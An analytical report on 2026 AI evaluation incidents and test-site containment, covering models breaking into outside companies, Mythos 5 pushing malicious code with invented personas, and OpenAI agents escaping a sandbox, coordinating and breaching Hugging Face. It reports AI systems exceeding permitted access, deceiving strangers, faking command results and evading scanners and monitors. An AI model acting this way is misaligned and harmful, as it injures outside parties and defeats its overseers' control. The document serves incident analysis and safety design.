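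Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that in one case the model guessed a password at a real company that shared the fictional target's name. In the other two, it searched the web for that name and found other companies' credentials in public online repositories. Google says that the model stopped in all three cases and that Google made sure the companies knew. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had not thought the hacks required public disclosure and confirmed them after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*.

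Irregular maintains that all of these disclosures concern one issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, largely agrees and argues that the story is more about supplier management than model capability. The single-issue view is right in one respect, since an estimate of how often test sites fail should count one faulty environment here rather than four independent failures.

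But a shared cause does not make the break-ins a single incident, as the computer scientist Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told The Record. Claude attacked the organisations in three different ways, and each had its own losses. Several developers' models may have attacked the website with the unlucky name, since Irregular says different models targeted it and a few of Irregular's customers were involved. This is hard for outsiders to see because the developers made separate announcements.

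The two companies' accounts also conflict on the number of scenarios. Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different one. Irregular may mean only the scenario with the matching name, which its account focuses on. If so, the open connection was the more general fault, because a different name would have prevented the attacks on that website but not the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets.

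Even the matching name has not been fully explained. Irregular says that it normally checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real company or website. It attributes the failure to a human oversight, but also says that the real domain was not widely known and warns that people can register new domains after a test has been designed. Woodward points out that these are three different causes. Checking names again before each run would help if someone registered the domain after the test was designed, but if the domain already existed, Irregular needs a better check. The domain's registration date would do much to settle which explanation is right, but Irregular has not named the site.

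### Who should have checked

Anthropic wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access, and Irregular ran the environment that determined whether this was true. Either company could have checked the prompt against the environment before starting a run, but apparently neither had assigned anyone to do so.

There is a good case for blaming Irregular. It built the environment, chose the name and could examine the network settings directly. Its clients were paying for computer security expertise, and keeping a sealed test off the internet requires no advanced research. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls this a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Meta also publicly blamed Irregular, and Willison (2026) quotes its spokesperson attributing the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular,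 an independent testing company Meta uses".

But the developers had chosen to run their models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic admits that it had largely been relying on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which someone else controlled in these tests. A developer that pays a contractor to build a sandbox still decides whether to put a model without the usual safeguards inside, and it should want evidence that the sandbox is closed before it does. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester follows similar reasoning in its letter, which includes questions for Meta about the company's own containment, its detection of unusual activity and its procedure for authorising reduced safeguards.

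Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is sensible because it gives the company no reason to wait for its supplier. It does not settle who was at fault, and Anthropic does not claim that it does.

Any of the four developers could have asked Irregular for the results of a connection test, but none of them found the fault before Anthropic's review in July. Having several clients may have made the fault harder to find, because a developer that sees its competitors using the same contractor can easily assume that one of them has already inspected the environment. No public evidence shows that the developers reasoned this way.

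Sharing a contractor did help once Anthropic had found the problem, because Irregular could look for the same fault in its other clients' tests. But the contractor may be the only party that knows how far the problem extends. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said that it had already told all the relevant developers, which included Google. In a post later that month, it said that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's incidents did not become public until September.

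Irregular may have been right to let its clients make their own announcements, but an outsider trying to judge the scale of the problem in August would have counted three affected developers when there were four.

Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration", which suggest different failures. It says neither company knew the connection was open, and Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally. By these accounts, both companies wrongly believed the connection was closed, so they did not misunderstand each other on that point. Perhaps they had different ideas about what the settings should be, since Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its clients "to prevent future misunderstandings". Neither company has said exactly what the other misunderstood.

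A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular also can't explain why models from OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that OpenAI and Meta blame a misconfiguration, and Google blames a bug in the testing environment. A fault in a shared environment is a simpler explanation than four separate misunderstandings with the same result.

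Even if there was a misunderstanding, it explains only how the mismatch between the prompt and the network arose. The mismatch could last for months because nobody tested the connection. Closing the connection does not seem to have been difficult. Semafor reported on 7 August that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new process for containing them.

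## Realistic conditions and internet access: the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI's testers chose an open internet connection to make the test realistic, whereas the one in Irregular's tests was a mistake. In late July 2026, two models used UK AISI's connection to act against systems and people outside the test. Realism is a legitimate aim, so the question is how much access the test needed.

### What realism adds to a test

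A test is realistic to the extent that its conditions match the situation it is meant to predict. For a cyber test, that situation is usually an attack by a competent person with a capable model, plenty of time and an ordinary internet connection. Such a person can download missing tools, read the manuals for unfamiliar software and look up published flaws in the target's software. A model that can't do these things in a test may fail only because the sandbox lacks a software package, and its failure then doesn't predict how it would perform for an attacker who can install the package in a minute.

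Realism can also change how a model behaves, because a model that recognises a test may act as it thinks the tester wants. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models are getting better at noticing synthetic data and contrived obstacles, so an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were.

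But live internet access can also spoil a measurement, as it did when Kimi K3 copied a test's answers from GitHub. PKM Wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* summarises Anthropic's findings on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. In two cases, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that a question came from a benchmark, worked out which one and decrypted the answer key. Another 16 attempts failed. Unintended solutions of all kinds were more common when several agents worked together (0.87% of problems) than when one worked alone (0.24%). Open access can make a test less realistic in this respect, because a real attacker has no answer key to find.

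Testers also give up realism elsewhere when its drawbacks are too great. "The Last Ones", for example, has no active defenders, although many real companies do. Internet access is one of several features that add realism, and testers can provide only part of it.

### Between an open connection and none

One intermediate setting is a list of approved destinations, with everything else blocked. This works well for services that only supply software, but badly for a site like GitHub, which hosts many security tools and also lets anyone with an account publish code and write to strangers. A tester could reasonably approve GitHub for downloads and unintentionally allow those other activities too. The rule has to cover what the agent may do at each destination, for example by allowing downloads and blocking logins and uploads.

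Cached copies avoid this problem. The tester saves tools, manuals and web pages in advance and supplies them from a machine inside the sandbox, so the agent's requests never reach an outsider. However, the tester must guess what the agent will need, and the copies go out of date. The machine supplying them must have no route to the internet, unlike the download service that OpenAI's models exploited in July.

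Under supervised access, the agent can use the live internet, but a person or program must approve each outside action. ARC Evals did this by hand when it tested earlier models on the web. Manual approval is much less practical in a run that lasts more than a day, so a large site needs an automated reviewer that checks each action against the scope of the test. By the end of August, Anthropic had deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also checks for models that unexpectedly obtain internet access. A test like the institute's would need an additional rule, because its agents were expected to have internet access and misused it.

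### The July test

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. According to OpenAI, each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The institute's sandbox separated the agents from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

The institute found 19 out-of-scope actions, all by two models:

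| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 left its scope in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The other five models never did, but they had only about nine runs each, so this is weak evidence that they are safer. A model with the same underlying rate as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine independent runs about 12% of the time.

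The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so part of its behaviour depended on what that agent had done. In its second out-of-scope action, the model made a server carrying attack code reachable from the internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

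In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram of the episode from the institute's technical report. According to the diagram, the agent searched the internet for words related to the test's setting and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the task. It then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainers to accept the code. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and had a second account vouch for it.

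A human maintainer refused the code. The institute has found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

On 28 July, data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, set off the general security alarm. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. The institute stopped all related evaluations within about an hour and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

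The response was fast, but the discovery came late, since the out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July. The discovery was also partly luck, because the alarm reacted to Tor, and an agent that used only ordinary web connections might have gone on for longer. The agent replied to the public warning about the malware, so it was still running when the warning appeared. At that stage, a stranger had become suspicious of activity that the test site should have caught itself.

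### The institute's own account of the causes

UK AISI attributes the incident partly to the agents' persistence and partly to its own choices. The first of these choices was to allow internet access by default in its cyber tests, in which agents practise attacks. The institute already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It now says that testers must justify internet access each time.

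Willison was surprised that the agents had no network sandboxing. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the lack of sandboxing and the disabled classifiers, but the institute says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity.

Willison's view is easier to hold in hindsight, and few people would have predicted the fake identities in particular. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, four days before the institute's evaluation began, so it was already public knowledge that current models might attack a real company while trying to complete a cyber exercise. The institute had time to postpone a routine test, even if four days may have been too short to build new network controls.

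The institute admits that it had considered open access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The original judgement may well have been right, since an older model would probably have struggled to keep up a deception over many hours. The institute is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts by the time it published its findings. Finding no similar behaviour would support the earlier decision but not the decision to keep the same default for Mythos 5.

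Another cause was the lack of explicit limits on agents' internet use. The prompt did not forbid contacting strangers or deceiving them. The institute says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as their developers intend, needed such instructions. In effect, it was relying on the model's judgement as a safeguard after opening the network and removing the classifiers. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) takes the opposite position, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

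Better instructions would probably have prevented some of the 19 actions, especially grey-area ones such as registering accounts with outside services. They might not have prevented the worst one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The model evidently had the relevant information, so an extra sentence in the prompt may not have changed what it did.

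The institute also made the task harder by mistake in some runs, where an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by leaving the intended scope. The institute sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions. But it adds that some agents left their scope even when they had the instructions they needed, so the errors explain only part of the behaviour. The errors also made the agents' failures less informative, however realistic the internet access was.

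Finally, nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran. The institute says a monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing one. The lack of a monitor would have mattered less if the network had been closed.

### Anthropic's October report

Cyber tests are an extreme case because the tester asks the model to attack something. Anthropic has since found that models can also take unauthorised actions on real websites during ordinary research tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

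Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins it reported in July and September.

Two of the cases began as ordinary tasks. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and ran commands there to finish its calculations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form.

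Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police department flagged the tip as spam and did not forward it to its crime centre. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

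Several of these cases resemble the institute's. Anthropic says that many began with unclear or impossible tasks, and the instructions to Haiku 4.5, like the institute's prompt, did not mention the action that caused the trouble. The cases also show that restricting an agent to reading web pages is not a complete solution, because badly designed websites can treat a request for a page as a command or give any visitor a working access token. Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses in some of its fetching tools to block certain attacks, but models including Claude Opus 5 used link shorteners to get around the limit.

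Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, after earlier doing so only for some high-risk and cyber evaluations. The cutoff will last until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch these behaviours. Anthropic has not announced restoring access.

The company also built measures to detect and block the behaviours, which stopped every reported case in its tests. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. If training has been rewarding such workarounds, a network block will contain them during tests but won't make the models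 less likely to use them elsewhere.

Some of the behaviour took place outside tests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* describes an internal statistics project in which a model obtained vote counts from the US state of Georgia without paying the usual fee. Nobody had asked it to get around the payment. A cutoff for evaluations would not have prevented this, because the model was doing real work. The new blocking measures also cover most of Anthropic's internal use of agents.

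OpenAI has made a similar decision about training. In one incident, agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open each other's files, so they uploaded the spreadsheet to a public service. OpenAI repaired the file system and later disabled live internet access during training, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report.

### Which tasks needed the live internet

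The institute said it opened the connection in July because the agents needed to download tools and were supposed to work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

The institute could have let agents download tools without an open internet connection by keeping a large collection of security software on a local machine. That would have met most of the need, and the institute could have added anything that agents often asked for and could not find. The agents' task did not require the internet either, since the systems they had to attack were all inside the range. OpenAI reports that neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-scope actions was necessary to complete the task.

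The second reason is stronger in general but does not fit this test very well. Someone attacking a real company can look up its staff, suppliers and software, then deceive those people or tamper with that software. Open internet access gave the agents the same reach, but the institute's range was a simulation, and the strangers whom the agents approached had no connection to it. An agent that searched the internet for a way in could find only coincidental matches, which is apparently how Mythos 5 came to target an unrelated project.

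A defender of the institute could reply that testers can't foresee everything a capable agent will try, and that a restricted network would hide unexpected behaviour. This argument has some merit. The July test revealed sustained deception that nobody had asked for, which the institute describes as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

But the institute and Anthropic later reproduced the behaviour without involving the public. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Both teams knew what to look for, and might never have built these simulations without the incident. Even so, testers can use simulated people to find out whether a model will deceive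 strangers.

The institute exposed real people to an attack, but this did not solve the usual problem with invented strangers, which is that the model may realise they are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and that it had done the same in the original incident.

Other tasks have a better claim to live access:

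| Task | Does it need the live internet? | Main drawback of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading tools for a cyber range | No; a local collection will do | It may lack a tool that the agent wants |
| Looking up manuals and published flaws | Seldom; saved pages usually suffice | Saved pages go out of date |
| Attacking the range itself | No; the targets are inside | None |
| Deceiving people or tampering with a supplier's software | No; testers can simulate both | Simulations take work, and the model may see through them |
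| Filling in online forms | No; a practice copy will do | If the copy fails, the site must also block the real form |
| Searching the current web | Yes | Saved pages can't test how a model handles new information |

Web search is the hardest case because the live internet is part of the ability being measured. According to Search Engine Journal, the public benchmarks developers use to compare their models' web searching run on the live internet by default. A developer that switches to saved pages may no longer be able to compare its scores with its competitors'. Anthropic has accepted some loss of this kind by dropping several public evaluations and taking others offline. For tests that must stay online, supervised access is probably the best available setting, provided the supervisor can recognise a harmful form submission as readily as an attempted break-in.

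## Warning signs and the authority to stop a test: OpenAI and Hugging Face

UK AISI stopped its tests within an hour of its first alarm. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, and security tools raised two alarms in the meantime. OpenAI let its cyber tests continue after the 27 June alarm and resumed them two days after the 5 July one. Software flaws let the agents out of their sandbox, but people had several chances to stop them.

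### How a warning can reach people and change nothing

A warning sign is an observation that a test may be going wrong, made while there is still time to act. It does not have to prove that anyone has been harmed. Escalation means passing the observation to someone who knows more or has more authority. Stop authority is the right to halt and restart a test. Without escalation, a person with that authority may never hear about the warning sign.

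Different teams can interpret the same observation differently. A security team looks for intruders, so when it traces a suspicious scan to a cyber evaluation, it may consider the scan innocent because the models in that evaluation are supposed to attack something. A researcher who studies model behaviour could find that origin alarming, because the models had one practice target and have moved on to something else. But the researcher may not know which machines the scan reached or what an attacker could do from there.

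OpenAI now acknowledges that agent misbehaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. In 2026 the intruder in OpenAI's network was the model being tested, so the security team and the alignment researchers were looking at the same problem.

### Six weeks of signals

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving each other notes in the service the company had set up for software downloads. On 12 May, one asked whether any other agent had a file that was missing from its task. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the download service as a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told.

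Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists several other cases of odd behaviour that OpenAI discovered that week, on 25 May. In one, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. Agents also took over a public wiki to share tips on cheating in evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not say when it had learned of this, so the company may have had more warnings than its incident report lists.

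On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep inside OpenAI's research network. A port sweep checks which services on other machines will accept a connection, and attackers often start with one. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the download service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

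Agents had gained administrator rights over the download service the evening before. The responders do not seem to have discovered this on 27 June, and the agents kept using those rights for another week. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken control, and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board.

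OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or why communication between agents mattered. But its on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, while investigating the same service, and this important finding did not reach those leaders.

On 7 July, OpenAI approved a restart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes what followed. OpenAI's researchers launched ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July (UTC), only about three hours after the earliest runs that METR studied had started.

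### The attack and its late discovery

The agents got out through unknown flaws in the download service. They collected credentials that other people had exposed online and used them, along with other flaws, to break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on OpenAI's research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors. To check their coverage, the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the runs that produced them. They concluded that the agents they studied accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts, most of which had gaps,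 captured only a little over 90% of it.

To stop the attack, OpenAI would have had to halt the whole batch, because ending one suspicious run would have removed only one participant among hundreds. An agent could also pass its work to others. The agent that founded the board, for example, sent its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and much more computing budget left.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, apparently by accident. They included all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, when OpenAI still did not know that its models were involved.

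Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual credential use inside OpenAI's own network, where agents were attacking again. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

The agents did serious damage in those five and a half hours. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they controlled the machine running their environment, and they later gained administrator access to a whole research cluster.

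On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attackers had used them.

After OpenAI decided to stop, the shutdown took days. It blocked all new ExploitGym runs on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use.

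### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the monitors that read transcripts elsewhere in the company did not cover these tests. OpenAI had concentrated the monitors on staff use of its newest models and on its frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. That ranking was sensible as long as the sandbox held, since a model helping an employee can reach real code and systems. But the cyber tests ran with the classifiers off, which left the sandbox as the main safeguard.

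In August, OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its newest monitors running. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

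A margin of about 30 hours is consistent with an escape late on 9 July. But OpenAI's timeline shows agents reaching an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before data was taken from the first Hugging Face server. An alert then would have left far more time.

The replay probably overstates somewhat how well the monitors would have performed, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods during the investigation specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour in this incident. A more basic problem is that paging somebody does not stop a test. An alarm reached staff on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and they understood much of what it meant. OpenAI estimated how soon responders might have learned of the escape, but the responders would still have had to decide to act on it.

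A real case in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning, apparently for 11 days. This time the company had the alert and was willing to stop, though this is only one case.

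Agents may also learn to falsify the transcripts that monitors rely on. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had faked the result of a command. All the cases it found were small experiments, and the steps that set them up were still visible. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use, while METR says the faked results appeared in the transcripts it received. Both can be true only if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received. Comparing transcripts with network logs makes such deception harder, and OpenAI now does this automatically for sensitive work.

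### What staff could have known at the time

Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted on 27 June that the agents would attack Hugging Face. The activity the responders had found was inside OpenAI's network and came from a test meant to make models attack things. Cyber tests all look like attacks, so an engineer who stopped them for that reason would have to stop every one. Ending a long run also throws away work that may have taken days.

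The responders knew that agents meant to work separately were communicating and were using a download service to reach other machines. Both were outside the test's scope. A rule that staff must halt a run when an agent acts on any system other than its assigned target would have required them to stop the test, without relying on a tired engineer's estimate of how bad things might get.

Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have led someone to inspect the download service and find the administrator accounts a week sooner. It might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents in July used different flaws and OpenAI would presumably have repaired the service and restarted the test, as it did later.

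For that reason, the restart on 7 July looks like the more serious mistake. By then responders knew that agents had taken over a shared service, but they treated this mainly as a software fault. They fixed the fault and rebuilt the service. This is a good response to a human intruder, who then has to find a new way in and may give up. But OpenAI was about to launch tens of thousands of agents on the same evaluation, with access to the same kind of service.

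On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. This was some evidence that the repair had closed the old route, but little evidence about whether agents would find another. A good restart rule would have required either a reason to think that agents would not look for another route or a monitor to catch them if they did. OpenAI had suitable monitors running elsewhere in the company. Connecting them to these tests might have delayed the restart, but the delay would have been small compared with the weeks of work the company lost afterwards.

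The late May sighting is harder to judge because OpenAI has said so little about it. It may have looked trivial at the time, since the earliest notes were from agents asking for missing files, but it was potentially the most valuable warning. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to the download service and the messages in it. This model was evidently the prototype behind most of the attack. OpenAI found that unauthorised data sharing between agents increased sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the prototype, and that training had reinforced such behaviour. If someone had closed the message board at the end of May, the new model would have had no board to learn from when its training began.

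OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". The stronger wording seems fair for 27 June and 5 July. Whether it is fair for late May depends on what the team saw and whether it had anywhere to report it.

OpenAI could stop a model when people recognised the problem. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff had been using internally on long tasks. The model got around its sandbox to post on GitHub, and in another case split an access token into pieces so that a security scanner would not detect it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session before letting a limited group of staff use the model again. Staff had been monitoring this model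 from the start, and OpenAI treated a pause as a normal part of trying it out. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day it connected its other agents with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's new rules

In August, OpenAI announced changes to its plan for responding to safety incidents. It is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security controls.

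The signals of late May and 27 June would each have matched at least one of these triggers, as expected, since OpenAI chose the triggers after the incident. The triggers will work less well for new kinds of misbehaviour, so staff also need a way to report something that merely looks wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that under a framework announced in September, any employee can flag misalignment for investigation. Such a channel might have helped the team that saw the message board in May.

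For the most severe alerts, the system now pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a sufficient reason under the new rule.

The new rule's effect depends on what counts as a false positive. The alarm of 27 June was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, but the responders could explain the scanning as part of a cyber test. If staff may dismiss an alert because they know where the activity came from, the new rule could lead to the same decision as the old practice. A safer definition would count an alert as a false positive only if the agent stayed within the scope of its test.

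If staff had applied the rule on 19 July and paused the runs 30 minutes after the alert, the pause would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets.

Even so, the timetable is slow compared with the agents. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something, and responders then have another 30. On 11 July, live credentials appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after data first leaked from a Hugging Face server. A pause after an hour would have limited the attack, which took most of a day to spread, but would have been too late to prevent the first theft. The alert therefore has to come when agents leave the sandbox, before they find a target.

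OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify the people affected and approve a restart, but it has not published the names or positions. It is building tools that can halt every run of a given evaluation or type of agent at once. Such tools would have shortened the search for remaining copies in July.

The last part of the plan is automatic shutdown. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end an evaluation if the people it paged did not answer, and it eventually wanted shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language report *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* says the system can already stop affected work in critical cases. Ending a test when nobody answers is a useful precaution, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when staff answered and made the wrong decision. Only a system that stops a run before staff review it would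 have prevented that, and such a system would also stop many harmless runs.

### The cost of false alarms

When real incidents are rare, even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms. In Anthropic's first review, 6 of 141,006 runs contained an incident. Suppose a monitor catches all six and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the other runs. It will raise about 141 false alarms, which is roughly 96% of all its alarms. Responders who have dismissed twenty alarms in a row may check the next one less carefully.

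This does not mean that they should ignore the alarms. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of a pause, and *L* the harm that the pause would prevent if the alarm is real. Pausing is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

In the example, *p* is about 4%, so a pause makes sense if the harm it could prevent is more than about 25 times the harm the pause does. Breaking into another company surely does more than 25 times as much harm as delaying one run for half an hour. The comparison is closer if every alarm stops tens of thousands of agents, or if a paused run has to start over. A site can make pauses less disruptive, for example by regularly saving the state of each run.

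OpenAI checks model activity in stages to try to send fewer false alarms to people. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, simple classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI deliberately accepts many false alarms at this stage. An AI reviewer then examines the flagged activity, and an investigating agent looks at whatever still seems suspicious. The system also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag, in case they missed something. Activity from frontier training runs skips the classifiers and goes straight to the reviewer.

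OpenAI estimated in August that all this checking adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A site can also be tempted to make monitors less sensitive once they become a nuisance. OpenAI says it made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt staff less often. It believes this has not weakened them, but a site can check that only by continuing to test the monitors on known failures.

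### Who should be able to stop a test

Rocket ranges have faced a similar problem for decades. A rocket that goes off course can threaten a town within minutes, and the people who built it will be reluctant to destroy it. American ranges traditionally gave that decision to a safety officer who worked for the range, not the rocket's owner. Before launch, range staff worked out how far the rocket could stray without endangering the public. If it crossed that limit, the officer sent a radio command to destroy it, without needing to know what had gone wrong or whether the mission could still succeed. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, its two boosters kept flying until the range safety officer destroyed them. Many rockets now carry an automatic system that applies such limits without waiting for a person.

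A false alarm does less harm at a test site than at a rocket range, because a paused run can usually continue later, while destroying a rocket ends the mission. That is a reason for test sites to set stricter limits than rocket ranges do. But those limits can be harder to apply, since deciding whether an agent has left its scope can take more judgement than measuring a rocket's position. The closest equivalent to a rocket crossing its boundary is a connection to the outside world from a test that is supposed to have none.

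Range safety also depends on equipment that works separately from the rest of the rocket. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for its monitoring tool, so they might also be able to attack a shutdown system on the same network. A shutdown system needs realistic testing too. On the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the automatic system fired its explosive charges, but the rocket flew on for about 40 seconds before breaking up.

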